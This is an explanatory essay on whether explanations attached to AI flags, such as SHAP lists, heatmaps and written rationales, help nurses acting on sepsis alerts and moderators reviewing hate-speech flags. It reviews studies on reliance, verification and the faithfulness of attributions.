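# Do Explanations of an AI Flag Help the Clinicians and Content Moderators Who Must Act on It?

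## What a flag and its explanation look like to the person who must act

Hospitals and social media companies run software over far more cases than their staff could read, and the software flags the few that may need action. A flag is a model's output that picks out a patient, a scan or a post for attention. A professional then decides what to do about it, and often has to say why. Since a modern model may combine hundreds of inputs in ways that nobody can follow by eye, developers often attach an explanation to the flag, typically a display of the inputs that raised the score. The field that produces these displays is called explainable AI. The hope is that someone who can see the grounds for a flag will find it easier to accept the right flags and reject the wrong ones.

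How much an explanation could help depends on the job. Responding to a sepsis alert in an emergency department is quite different from reviewing a hate-speech flag on a social media platform.

### A sepsis alert

Sepsis is a response to infection in which the body damages its own organs. Its early signs, such as a fast pulse, fever or confusion, also occur in many milder illnesses. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes COMPOSER, a neural network used at two emergency departments in San Diego. Every hour, it uses each patient's vital signs, lab results, medications and history to estimate the risk of sepsis within the next four hours. If the score crosses a threshold, a nurse who opens the patient's chart sees a warning and the top reasons for the score. The nurse can answer that no infection is suspected,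 that treatment or a workup is already in progress, or that the nurse will notify the doctor immediately. Nurses chose to notify the doctor in over half of their answers.

The nurse decides whether to interrupt a doctor, who may have 15 to 20 patients, and the doctor decides whether to treat. Both must decide quickly. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026), which writes the international guidelines, recommends antibiotics ideally within one hour if sepsis is probable or the patient may be in septic shock (a dangerous fall in blood pressure). If sepsis is possible and there is no shock, it suggests a rapid investigation, with antibiotics within three hours if concern persists. If infection looks unlikely, it suggests holding off on antibiotics and watching the patient closely.

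Wrongly rejecting a flag delays treatment. In San Diego, answering "no infection suspected" also silences the alert for eight hours. *Presenting Symptoms and Antibiotic Timing Among Hospitalized Adults With Presumed Sepsis* (Conlon, Seelye and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of the effect of delay. It covers 29,647 patients at hospitals across Michigan. Antibiotics were counted as timely within three hours of arrival for patients with low blood pressure and within five hours for the rest. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, 18.9% of those treated on time died within 30 days, compared with 21.0% of those treated late. The study was not randomised, and among patients with low blood pressure the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

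The opposite mistake, treating a patient who has no bacterial infection, is harder to notice. *A case–control study evaluating the unnecessary use of intravenous broad-spectrum antibiotics* (Bae, Smith and Monogue, 2022) reviewed the records of 218 emergency patients given these drugs for suspected sepsis and found that 35.9% had no bacterial infection. Such patients risk side effects for no benefit, and heavy use of the drugs may breed resistant bacteria that later harm other people. The evidence for that last harm is thin. A review from May 2026, *Clinical Outcomes for Emergency Department Presentations of Sepsis*, found only three papers on adverse outcomes after hospitals sped up sepsis treatment. Two found no increase in the harms they tracked. In the third, the rate of multidrug-resistant organisms rose from 0.35% to 0.72%.

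False flags are common, and they also use up attention. The Epic Sepsis Model may be the most widely used product of this kind in the United States. Its second version was running in 731 hospitals in August 2025 and scores every patient every 15 minutes. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it in four health systems. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients went on to develop sepsis. COMPOSER's figure was about 20%, at a threshold that catches 80% of cases. A nurse who dismisses a sepsis flag will therefore usually be right, which makes it easy to miss the flags that are correct.

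The nurse has to justify the decision to the doctor, and the doctor has to justify it to colleagues, to the patient and in the medical record. American hospitals also answer to the government, whose SEP-1 quality measure requires broad-spectrum antibiotics within three hours of the onset of sepsis (*Trends in Empiric Broad-Spectrum Antibiotic Use for Suspected Community-Onset Sepsis*, 2024). This deadline pushes clinicians towards treating.

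### A post flagged as hate speech

Suppose somebody writes, under a news story about refugees, "They're rats. Drive them out of our town." A classifier gives the post a high score for hate speech and puts it in a moderator's queue. The moderator decides whether it breaks the platform's rules. Moderators work so quickly that *Explainability and Hate Speech* (2024), an experiment with professional moderators, considers a saving of 1.34 seconds per post worthwhile.

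On the largest platforms, there may be no moderator to act on a flag. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that AI does half of the content review at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and that the company expects that share to grow. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes people as "at the center", but the tasks it lists for its experts are writing the policies and designing, training and evaluating the AI systems. Presumably, the posts that still reach a human reviewer will increasingly be the difficult ones.

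A refugee might write, "My neighbour called us rats and told us to get out of town," using nearly the same words as the first, abusive post. A moderator who accepts a flag on the refugee's post removes a complaint about abuse and silences its target. Rejecting the flag on the first post leaves the abuse up for its targets to read. The Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews Meta's decisions, has for years urged protection against needless removals and better explanation, according to its co-chairs Aswad, Carozza and colleagues in *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*.

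The moderator's reasons have to satisfy the person who posted the content, who may appeal, as well as whoever reported it and the company's quality checkers. Some laws also require platforms to give reasons. Unlike a delay in giving an antibiotic, a wrong removal can be reversed on appeal, but only if the appeal reaches someone able to act on it. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) reports complaints from Meta employees that wrongful removals are now harder for users to reverse. Meta replied that its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans and that users can still appeal.

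### The forms an explanation can take

The most common explanation of a flag on a patient is a ranked list of features, the individual inputs to the model. The nurse might see "lactate 3.4, heart rate 118, age 71", with a bar beside each to show how far it raised the score. This is feature attribution, which assigns each input a share of the output. Sheng, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare*, reviewed 43 papers on interfaces for health professionals and found that designers often put the patient's actual values next to the bars, so that a clinician can see both the lactate level and how much it mattered.

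For an image, feature attribution takes the form of a heatmap. A doctor looking for the source of an infection may order a chest X-ray, and a second model may flag pneumonia and colour the patch of lung that influenced its output. Two of the twelve clinicians whom Sheng and colleagues interviewed worried that the colours could be confused with the scan underneath. A switch to turn the overlay off addresses that. For a moderator, feature attribution highlights words instead. It might highlight "rats" and "drive them out" in the first post, and "rats" and "get out" just as brightly in the refugee's complaint.

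Other displays offer cases for comparison. A doctor may see earlier patients with similar lab results and their outcomes, or a contrasting case with a different outcome. One chest X-ray system in the review by Sheng and colleagues used contrasting images because physicians said they already compared normal and abnormal films. A moderator could see an earlier post that likened a group to vermin, along with the reviewer's decision.

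The last kind of explanation is a written rationale, now usually generated by a language model. For the post it might read, "This compares refugees to vermin and calls for their expulsion, which breaks the rule against dehumanising speech." For the patient it might connect the rising lactate with a recent urinary infection. *Before the Clinic* (Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher, 2025) reports from earlier interviews that clinicians also tend to treat a confidence score as a sort of explanation, although a score such as "85% confident" contains no reasons.

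After COMPOSER went live, 9.5% of sepsis patients died in hospital, compared with the 11.4% predicted from the earlier trend. Boussina and colleagues compared the periods before and after, without randomisation. Every nurse who saw the alert also saw the reasons for it, so the study can't separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of the alert. That would require a group of nurses who saw only the flag.

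### How Shapley values divide up a score

SHAP is a widely used method for calculating the bars in a ranked list. It borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Here, the members are the inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the model's usual output and its output for this patient.

A toy sepsis model might use heart rate and lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen. With neither input, the model gives a baseline risk of 5%. For one patient, it gives 15% with lactate alone, 10% with heart rate alone, and 30% with both. The explanation has to divide the rise of 25 percentage points between the two inputs.

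The difficulty is that each input's contribution depends on which one enters first. Shapley's solution is to try every order and take the average.

| Order of entry | Lactate adds | Heart rate adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate, then heart rate | 15 − 5 = 10 | 30 − 15 = 15 | 25 |
| Heart rate, then lactate | 30 − 10 = 20 | 10 − 5 = 5 | 25 |
| Average | **15** | **10** | **25** |

The nurse would see "lactate +15, heart rate +10". In general, the Shapley value of an input is the average, over all possible orders, of

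(output with the input and everything before it) − (output with only what came before it).

The shares always add up to the full rise, which is a large part of the method's appeal. But twenty inputs can be ordered in about 2.4 quintillion ways, so the software approximates the shares. It also has to replace the "unknown" inputs with other values, usually from other patients, which is one reason the accuracy of attributions needs separate testing.

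Even when the arithmetic is exact, clinicians can easily read too much into the result. Without the heart rate, the score would drop by 15 points, from 30% to 15%, but "Heart rate +10" suggests a drop of only 10. Lactate adds 10 points by itself and heart rate adds 5, and the remaining 10 arise only when the two occur together. Shapley's rule divides those 10 equally between them, and the screen doesn't show this.

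The points are not causes of illness either. Lactate rises because something is already wrong, and a drug that only lowered lactate would not cure the patient. The points also give no evidence that the flag is right, and for someone who has to act, thinking they do is the most serious misreading. A lactate of 3.4 is some evidence of sepsis, but the doctor already had that result from the lab. The 15 points show only that the model used it. They would add up just as well for a patient with no infection whose lactate is high after a seizure. If four in five of COMPOSER's flags are false, four in five of its lists of reasons are for patients who will not develop sepsis.

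### Explaining the model and explaining the case

The word "explanation" covers answers to two different questions. One is why the software produced this output, and the other is whether this patient has sepsis or this post breaks the rules. Feature attribution addresses the first question by explaining the model. Explanations of the case address the second, and they include a reference range that shows the lactate to be abnormal, a research paper on what that signifies, or the text of the policy that a post violates. Sheng and colleagues make a similar distinction, listing reference ranges and medical literature under "external knowledge", apart from explanations of how the AI works.

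An explanation can accurately describe how a model reached its output without telling the reader anything useful about the case. The first version of the Epic model took antibiotics as one of its inputs, which Wong and colleagues suggest may be part of why it performed poorly. An explanation of one of its flags might read "antibiotic ordered, +12". That could be an accurate account of the model, but it would be worthless to the doctor who ordered the antibiotic, because it only repeats the doctor's own suspicion. Conversely, the written rationale about refugees and vermin may be a sound reading of the post and still bear no relation to how the classifier arrived at its score. Researchers use the word "faithfulness" for how accurately an explanation reports what determined the output, and Bakumenko and colleagues warn against explanations that are merely plausible.

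An engineer who wants to repair the model needs, above all, an explanation that is faithful to how the model works. The nurse and the moderator owe other people reasons about the case itself. A doctor would not accept "the model weighted lactate heavily" as grounds for antibiotics, and an author whose post was removed wants to know which rule it broke. The displays in *Explainability and Hate Speech* explain the case, because they mark which parts of a post are harmful and why.

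Still, in the interviews that Bakumenko and colleagues draw on, clinicians wanted to know which variables had driven the model's output, and one intensive-care clinician wanted the equation and its weights. These requests make sense if the aim is to spot the model's errors. A doctor who learns that a flag rests mainly on a heart rate of 118, and who knows that the patient has just run for a bus, has good reason to discount the flag. This works only if the explanation accurately reflects what drove the flag and the doctor has information that the model lacked.

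### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

To test whether explanations help, researchers measure several things, including trust and reliance, which do not always rise and fall together. Trust is an attitude towards the model, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is behaviour, namely how far the model's output changes what a person decides. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that somebody may distrust a system and have to rely on it anyway. For example, a nurse with a full waiting room might have to rely on a flag despite distrusting the system that raised it.

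The goal is appropriate reliance, which means following the model when it is right, or better than the person's own judgment, and not otherwise. High trust and high reliance are not good in themselves, because the model is sometimes wrong. There are four possibilities for a yes-or-no flag.

| | The model is right | The model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The person follows it** | Appropriate reliance: the septic patient gets antibiotics | Over-reliance: the refugee's complaint comes down |
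| **The person overrides it** | Under-reliance: the septic patient waits | Appropriate reliance: the refugee's complaint stays up |

How accurate a sepsis alert needs to be depends on what the clinician does in response. An alert that is correct one time in five can be a good reason to check on the patient, but a poor reason to start antibiotics without checking. A nurse who passes on a flag that turns out to be false has not necessarily relied on it too much.

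The table also leaves out what the person would have done without the model. A moderator who would have removed the first post anyway is counted in the top left box without having relied on the flag. Many experiments therefore have participants decide, see the model's advice, and decide again. The informative cases are those in which the person and the model disagree at first, because they show whether people switch when only the model is right and hold firm when only they were right. Of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 recorded a first decision in this way. Working systems seldom allow this. COMPOSER's alert appears as the chart opens, before the nurse has recorded any view of the patient, so the hospital can tell from its logs what nurses did with the flags but not how far the flags changed their minds. A weakness of the reviewed experiments is that 20 of the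 22 recruited lay people rather than professionals.

When the judgement is a number instead of a yes or no, a common measure of reliance is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

If a doctor puts a patient's risk of sepsis at 10%, sees the model's 30%, and settles on 25%, the weight is (25 − 10) / (30 − 10) = 0.75. The doctor has moved three quarters of the way to the model's figure. A doctor who ignored the model would score 0, and one who adopted its figure would score 1. If the doctor's first estimate equals the model's, the formula divides by zero and the case has to be left out.

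If adding an explanation raises the average weight doctors give a model's advice from 0.5 to 0.75, the explanation is persuasive. The added weight helps when the model's estimate is closer to the truth than the doctor's and hurts when it is further away, but the average doesn't show which happened. Suppose half of the advice is right. A doctor who gives all of it a weight of 0.6 has the same average as one who gives 1.0 to the right advice and 0.2 to the wrong advice, but only the second can tell good advice from bad. Readers can see this difference only if researchers report the weights for right and wrong advice separately.

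## Theory: when an explanation could improve a decision

The standard argument for explanations is that they let professionals compare the model's reason for flagging a case with what they know, and override the flag if the reason is a bad one. For example, a sepsis alert might list a high white blood cell count first among its reasons. A doctor who knows that the patient takes steroids, which can raise that count without any infection, could then dismiss the alert.

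As with the patient who had run for a bus, this works only if the listed reason really drove the score and the doctor knows something the model did not take into account. The doctor must also take time to read the list and think about it.

The most demanding assumption is that the reasons given look bad when a flag is wrong and good when it is right. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that this often fails for both wrong and right flags. A model can give a plausible reason for a wrong flag, since a high lactate looks just as convincing after a seizure as it does in sepsis. It can also give a bad reason for a right flag. The patient on steroids may have sepsis as well, since steroids make infections more likely. Finding a bad reason weakens the support for the flag but doesn't show that the patient is well, so the doctor still has to work out the answer and the explanation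 has saved no time.

### What happens when people simply follow more often

An explanation can also change decisions without anyone checking anything. It may make the flag look better supported, so people follow it more often whether or not it is right. Simple arithmetic shows when that helps.

Let p be the probability that the model is right. People follow it at rate R when it is right and at rate W when it is wrong. In a yes-or-no decision, a person can end up correct either by following a right output or by rejecting a wrong one, so

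accuracy = pR + (1 − p)(1 − W)

Now suppose that an explanation raises both R and W by the same amount, d. People gain pd from following more right outputs and lose (1 − p)d from following more wrong ones. The net change is

pd − (1 − p)d = d(2p − 1)

This is positive if the model is right more than half the time and negative otherwise. The table gives an example with made-up rates. It includes a second explanation that does not change R but helps people reject wrong outputs.

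| | R | W | R − W | Accuracy if p = 0.8 | Accuracy if p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag alone | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| With an explanation that persuades | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| With an explanation that exposes errors | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Discernment, R − W, is how much more often people follow the model when it is right than when it is wrong. The persuasive explanation leaves discernment at 0.3, but with the better model it still raises accuracy from 0.74 to 0.80, the same amount as the explanation that exposes errors. An experimenter who tested only the better model and reported only accuracy could not tell the two explanations apart. With the worse model, the persuasive explanation lowers accuracy from 0.59 to 0.55.

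Schoeffer and colleagues (2023) show more generally, in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy*, that "blindly" following a model more often can raise expected accuracy even if people get no better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones.

For someone who responds to alerts, p is the share of alerts that are right, which can be far lower than the model's overall accuracy. If 10 of 1,000 patients have sepsis and a model flags 40 patients, including 8 of those 10, it classifies 966 of the 1,000 correctly. But only 8 of its 40 flags are right, so p is 0.2, roughly the figure for COMPOSER, the sepsis model in San Diego. With the same R and W as before, a persuasive explanation would lower accuracy on the flagged patients from 0.56 to 0.50. An explanation that raised both rates would have to raise R four times as much as W to break even.

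Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, though, and a hospital should not. A nurse who dismissed every alert would be right 80% of the time but would miss every case of sepsis that the system caught. If missing a septic patient is k times as bad as acting on a false alarm, following alerts more often reduces expected harm when pk is greater than 1 − p. At p = 0.2, k must be greater than 4. Missing sepsis is surely more than four times as bad as a needless conversation with the doctor, so a persuasive explanation might help when the nurse is deciding whether to call one. The difference in harm is smaller when a false alarm leads to a needless course of antibiotics.

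For a moderator, p depends on which posts reach the queue. If software settles the clear cases and moderators see only the doubtful ones, p may be close to 0.5, where a persuasive explanation barely changes accuracy. It would mostly swap one kind of mistake for another, with moderators leaving up fewer abusive posts but taking down more complaints like the refugee's.

Some evidence suggests that discernment is the larger problem in practice. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) separated the loss from following the model too often or too rarely overall, even with the best possible choice of cases, from the loss from following it on the wrong cases. They applied this to an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission questions with help from an AI. Participants followed the AI too often, but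 nearly all of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions. The benchmark was generous because it treated the answers to the questions as almost fully knowable, but a coarser version led to the same conclusion.

Researchers have given several accounts of what could widen the gap between R and W, and they disagree about how often explanations can do so.

### Information that the person does not already have

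*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proves that an ideal reasoner would gain nothing from any explanation computed from a model's inputs and output, such as a SHAP list. Someone who has the patient's chart and the risk score, and can draw every possible inference from them, already has everything that went into the list. If that person has all the model's inputs, the score adds nothing either.

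Nurses and doctors are not ideal reasoners, and an explanation can help them only by making up for their limitations. Guo and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. A person may not see the data clearly, and the explanation may help them find what matters with less effort. Or a person may have sound beliefs but choose badly under pressure, and comparing the model's reasons with their own may help them judge whether the output is right. Someone who knows nothing about the subject or the model cannot benefit in either way. An explanation would help them only if it contained direct information about the answer, such as the probability that the flag is correct.

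An explanation might well help a nurse who has just opened a chart with dozens of results. A line reading "lactate 3.4" could draw the nurse's attention to an unread result that came back ten minutes ago. The doctor who ordered the test and has been waiting for the result gains much less from the same line. Similarly, a moderator who has read all of a short post gains little from seeing two of its phrases highlighted.

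Researchers can estimate this potential before running an experiment. Guo and colleagues measure how well an ideal reasoner could do using only people's unaided decisions, then how much better it could do with the explanation as well. In one demonstration, they used chest X-rays to predict heart dysfunction and generated four kinds of explanation: two feature attributions (one of them SHAP), similar cases, and contrasting cases. None added much to the human decisions, which the researchers had inferred from radiologists' written reports. The X-rays themselves contained much useful information that those decisions did not reflect.

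Their reanalysis of two older experiments is more revealing. In one, by Lai and Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, which they did badly on their own. Highlighting the words that drove the model's output raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points. Highlighting random words raised it by 7. Random highlights contain no information about the review, so most of the 10-point gain can't have come from understanding the model's reasons. It more likely follows from the arithmetic above, because the model was much more accurate than the participants, and they accepted its answers more often when any highlights were on the screen.

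In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive or negative, which most people can do without help. Explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. According to the estimates for this task, the explanations added almost no information to what people's own decisions already contained, so a check beforehand would have predicted the disappointing result.

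*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) draws the related conclusion that a model should be judged by the value of its output combined with the human's own information. A high benchmark score measures only the model's value by itself. A sepsis model may be accurate but of little use if it mostly identifies patients whom doctors have already identified.

One response is to change what the bars measure. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) introduces a variant of SHAP that values information by how much it reveals about the true state of the case, not just the model's prediction. Performance was better with this variant than with an existing explanation method. The researchers still want it tested in real deployments, where the person or the model may have information the other lacks.

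### Explanations that let people verify the answer

Fok and Weld argue for a stricter condition, that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. In their main example, a person told only that a maze has a way out must solve the maze to check, but if the AI draws the route, anyone can follow it and see whether it goes through a wall. The answer to a factual question can also be hard to find but easy to check once the AI points to a sentence in a trusted source that contains it.

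Most explanations of flags don't work like this. Fok and Weld compiled 29 results from earlier experiments and sorted them by whether the explanation allowed verification. In all five where it did, people with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three the AI's recommendation and confidence score had been enough to achieve it without an explanation. Fok and Weld put toxicity detection and sepsis treatment in the group without verification.

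The pattern is striking, but the authors did the sorting themselves, after the results were known. Beating both the person and the AI is also a demanding standard. An explanation could improve a nurse's decisions compared with the flag alone and still not meet that standard.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman reject the claim that verification is necessary. They argue that an explanation that reveals nothing about the answer by itself can still be useful when combined with other information. In the white cell count example, the list of reasons can't verify that the patient has sepsis, but together with the doctor's knowledge of the steroids, it shows that the alert has little support. Fok and Weld accept that an explanation can sometimes expose a fatal flaw, as when a model diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung, but they think such cases are rare. The disagreement is therefore largely about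 how often explanations reveal a model's mistakes, which only experiments can settle. A trial with deliberately biased models, discussed under medical images, bears directly on this question.

Sepsis alerts pose a further problem because they forecast the next four hours, and nothing on the screen can prove a forecast correct. Two patients might have identical charts and alerts, and only one might develop sepsis. No explanation drawn from the chart could lead a nurse to follow one alert and reject the other, so R − W has a ceiling however good the explanation is. For this reason, Fok and Weld prefer to judge reliance by whether following the model was the better bet at the time. By that standard, a nurse who escalates a well-founded alert has acted appropriately even if the patient turns out to be fine.

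A clinician can verify some of the evidence. If an explanation of the case links to a positive urine culture, the clinician can open the result and confirm a likely source of infection. That would not settle whether the patient has sepsis, but Fok and Weld treat verification as a matter of degree. They expect that an explanation showing 90% of the route through a maze would also be useful.

The moderator may have all the evidence about the flagged post on the screen, so the difficulty is in judging it. Highlighting "rats" does not show whether the author is using the insult or reporting it. A written rationale that cites the rule against dehumanising speech is easier to check, because the moderator can compare the rule with the post. Even then, two careful moderators may disagree about whether the rule applies. Psychologists who study group decisions distinguish problems with a demonstrably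 correct answer from matters of judgement, and many decisions about hate speech fall between the two.

### The cost of checking

An explanation that lets people check an AI's answer helps only if they use it to check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat checking as a choice about effort. A person can do the task alone, check the AI's answer, or just accept it. Accepting takes almost no effort but risks a mistake. People will check more often if checking becomes easier relative to the alternatives or if the right answer becomes more valuable.

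When an AI helps with a reading comprehension question, reading its explanation may take about as much effort as reading the passage. People then have little reason to use the explanation, so they either answer the question themselves or accept the AI's answer. This could account for many of the experiments in which explanations failed to improve decisions.

The researchers tested the idea in five experiments with 731 people recruited online. Participants had to decide which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its route, which went through a wall when the suggestion was wrong. The main outcome was the rate of over-reliance, W in the formula.

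- **Harder mazes.** The mazes measured 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares. Drawing the route made no clear difference to over-reliance in the small and medium mazes. In the large ones it reduced over-reliance, and an exploratory analysis found that it also raised accuracy.
- **Harder explanations.** Some participants got the route as a list of directions ("left, up, right") instead of a line. They accepted more wrong answers than those who saw the line, and did no better than people with no explanation.
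- **Obvious errors.** In a small exploratory test, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall. Over-reliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw this version.
- **Higher rewards.** Over-reliance was lower when each correct maze earned a bonus of 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

In the last experiment, participants could give up part of their pay to get the AI's explanation. They gave up more for it in medium mazes than in small ones, and more for a drawn line than for written directions. These results support the idea that people weigh effort against reward.

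The line that turned blue is the clearest example of an explanation that directly reduces W. But these experiments used ideal explanations. A complete legal route proves that the exit is correct, while a bar chart of a patient's risk factors doesn't prove that the AI's flag is correct. Vasconcelos and colleagues say that SHAP gives users only a rough understanding of a model's output, and that their findings may not extend to high-stakes work or to toxicity judgements, which may have no single correct answer. Fok and Weld also count the maze experiments among their five successes, so the two accounts rest partly on the same evidence.

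On this account, the sepsis alert is like a large maze because checking it takes a lot of effort. Working out whether a patient is septic may take an examination, a search through the notes and a wait for lab results. An explanation such as "lactate +15, heart rate +10" saves very little of that effort, because the nurse still has to do all of those things to find out whether the alert is right. A summary of the recent culture results, the possible sources of infection and the drugs that might mimic sepsis would save more. The stakes give the nurse a strong reason to check, but checking also takes time away from 15 other patients.

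The post about refugees is more like a small maze. Reading it takes a few seconds, about as long as reading an explanation of it, so the theory predicts little effect on W. The theory predicts a larger effect for a two-hour video, or for a post that uses a coded insult the moderator has never seen, because a timestamp or a definition could replace a long search and the moderator could check it quickly.

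### Learning the limits of one's own judgement

An explanation might also help people who never use it to check a particular output. *Knowing (Not) to Know*, two experiments in the journal *Information Systems Research*, tested whether seeing how a model works in general can teach people when to doubt themselves.

In the first experiment, 149 German estate agents had to predict the listing prices of four flats. For each flat, they could make the prediction themselves or delegate it to an AI without seeing its answer. Beforehand, half saw SHAP plots of how features such as size and year of construction generally affected the AI's predictions. None saw explanations of the AI's predictions for the four flats.

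Without the plots, the agents overestimated their success rate by an average of 43 percentage points. With the plots, they overestimated it by 29 points, mainly because they were less confident. They also delegated more often, 54% of the time instead of 41%, and the average error across all the predictions fell from about €335,000 to €184,000.

Part of that improvement again comes from delegating more flats to an AI that was much better than the agents, which would have helped even if they had picked the flats at random. By a rough calculation, if agents had delegated 54% of flats and the average errors for delegated and retained flats had stayed the same, the overall average error would have fallen only to about €290,000. The rest of the drop suggests that agents became better at choosing which flats to keep. The plots did not improve agents' predictions for the flats they kept when they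 had to choose before seeing any details, which supports this. Still, the agents would have done better to delegate every flat, because the AI alone had an average error of only about €114,000.

The second experiment is a better test of discernment. The researchers recruited 200 people who worked in finance and insurance, and kept 152 after excluding those who were inattentive. The participants judged whether borrowers had repaid their loans, and could again delegate each case. The plots raised overall accuracy from 63.2% to 66%. Confidence fell by 6.5 points on loans people usually misjudged and by 3.6 points on loans they usually got right. The effect on confidence came mainly from participants who felt the AI's approach differed from their own.

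So the doubt was greater where it was warranted, but some of it was unwarranted. With sepsis alerts, a nurse might learn from such plots that the model gives great weight to breathing rate, realise that they have been neglecting it, and become less sure about dismissing alerts. But about four in five alerts are false, so most of those dismissals are correct. The new doubt would improve discernment only if it arose mainly over the true alerts.

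A moderator might learn from a general display that they tend to miss insults in an unfamiliar dialect, and pass those posts to a colleague who speaks it. The loan experiment tested something similar, except that participants delegated to the AI instead of a colleague. But participants in both experiments decided whether to delegate before they saw the AI's answer. A moderator already sees the model's flag, so when they lose confidence in their own reading of a post, the easiest thing to do is accept the flag.

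## Tests of whether attributions show what the model used

Researchers can test, without recruiting doctors, whether the reasons shown with a flag drove the score. But they rarely have a correct answer to compare the explanation with, because no one can read a neural network's reasons directly. They therefore test explanations indirectly, for example by breaking a model on purpose or by training it to use a cue they planted.

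### Heatmaps of a scrambled model

If a heatmap explains what a model has learned, it should change when someone destroys that learning. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this on Inception v3, a network that recognises everyday objects, and on smaller networks that recognise digits and clothes. They replaced the learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and drew a new heatmap at each step. In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a network could only memorise the labels, and compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

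The two methods that passed were the plain gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, and Grad-CAM, which colours broad regions and is common in medical imaging. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method, and its hybrid with Grad-CAM both failed. Their heatmaps hardly changed when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using any model. On a chest X-ray, such a heatmap might trace the ribs and the heart regardless of what the network had learned.

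Integrated Gradients adds up gradients on the way from a blank image to the real one. Scrambling the network soon destroyed the pattern of positive and negative pixels in the heatmap, but the outline of the bird in the picture was still visible. Someone who only glanced at the heatmap could easily have taken it for a sensible explanation.

Passing these tests shows that a heatmap depends on the model, but not that it identifies the right reason. Failing them is not conclusive either, because *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the images. When each picture contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted that object and passed. Developers of newer methods still use the check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to an image model with built-in heatmaps and found that randomising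 the weights changed the heatmaps a great deal.

### Heatmaps and radiologists' markings

In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) compared seven heatmap methods with radiologists. They trained networks on a large public collection of chest X-rays to recognise ten findings, such as fluid around the lungs. Two radiologists outlined the findings on the test images, and a separate group marked the same images as a human benchmark. A heatmap scored a hit if its brightest point fell inside the outline.

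Grad-CAM generally did best, but all seven methods did significantly worse than the radiologists. The gap was widest for findings that were small, had complex shapes or appeared in several places. The network was excellent at recognising support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, but Grad-CAM's brightest point fell on the device only 36% of the time, compared with 93% for the radiologists.

A doctor who wants the heatmap to point out the lesion needs it to highlight the right place, but this is an ambiguous test of faithfulness. A bright spot in the wrong place may accurately show that the network used the wrong part of the image. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the heatmap or the network was at fault.

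Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2026) use a thought experiment in *MedicalPatchNet* to show how misleading the comparison can be. Suppose every X-ray with a fracture carries the marker "R", every X-ray without one carries "L", and a network reads only the markers. A perfectly faithful heatmap would highlight the marker and never score a hit, while a useless one that coloured bones at random would sometimes hit a fracture and so score higher.

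Developers cite agreement with clinicians as evidence that their heatmaps work. *PulmoX-Net*, a 2026 paper on a chest X-ray classifier, reports that clinicians gave its heatmaps an average of 4.39 out of 5 for plausibility. All 100 heatmaps came from X-rays that the model had classified correctly, so the ratings don't show what a heatmap looks like when the model is wrong, which a doctor questioning a flag needs to know.

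### Planting an irrelevant cue

Researchers can work around the lack of a known correct answer by deciding in advance what the model will use. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, after pasting a hospital's tag onto the images of children who had not reached puberty. The networks learned this shortcut, and adding the tag to another child's X-ray changed the answer to "pre-puberty" more than 85% of the time. The researchers did the same with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and also used stripes and a blurred background as cues.

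The researchers then compared the heatmaps with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical and unrelated images score close to 0. The four methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 on the bone-age images, so they did pick out the tag. But they also scored between 0.46 and 0.61 for a network that ignored the tag. A highlighted tag is therefore only weak evidence that the model relied on it. None of the methods reliably revealed when a model used blur, which has no obvious location on the image to highlight.

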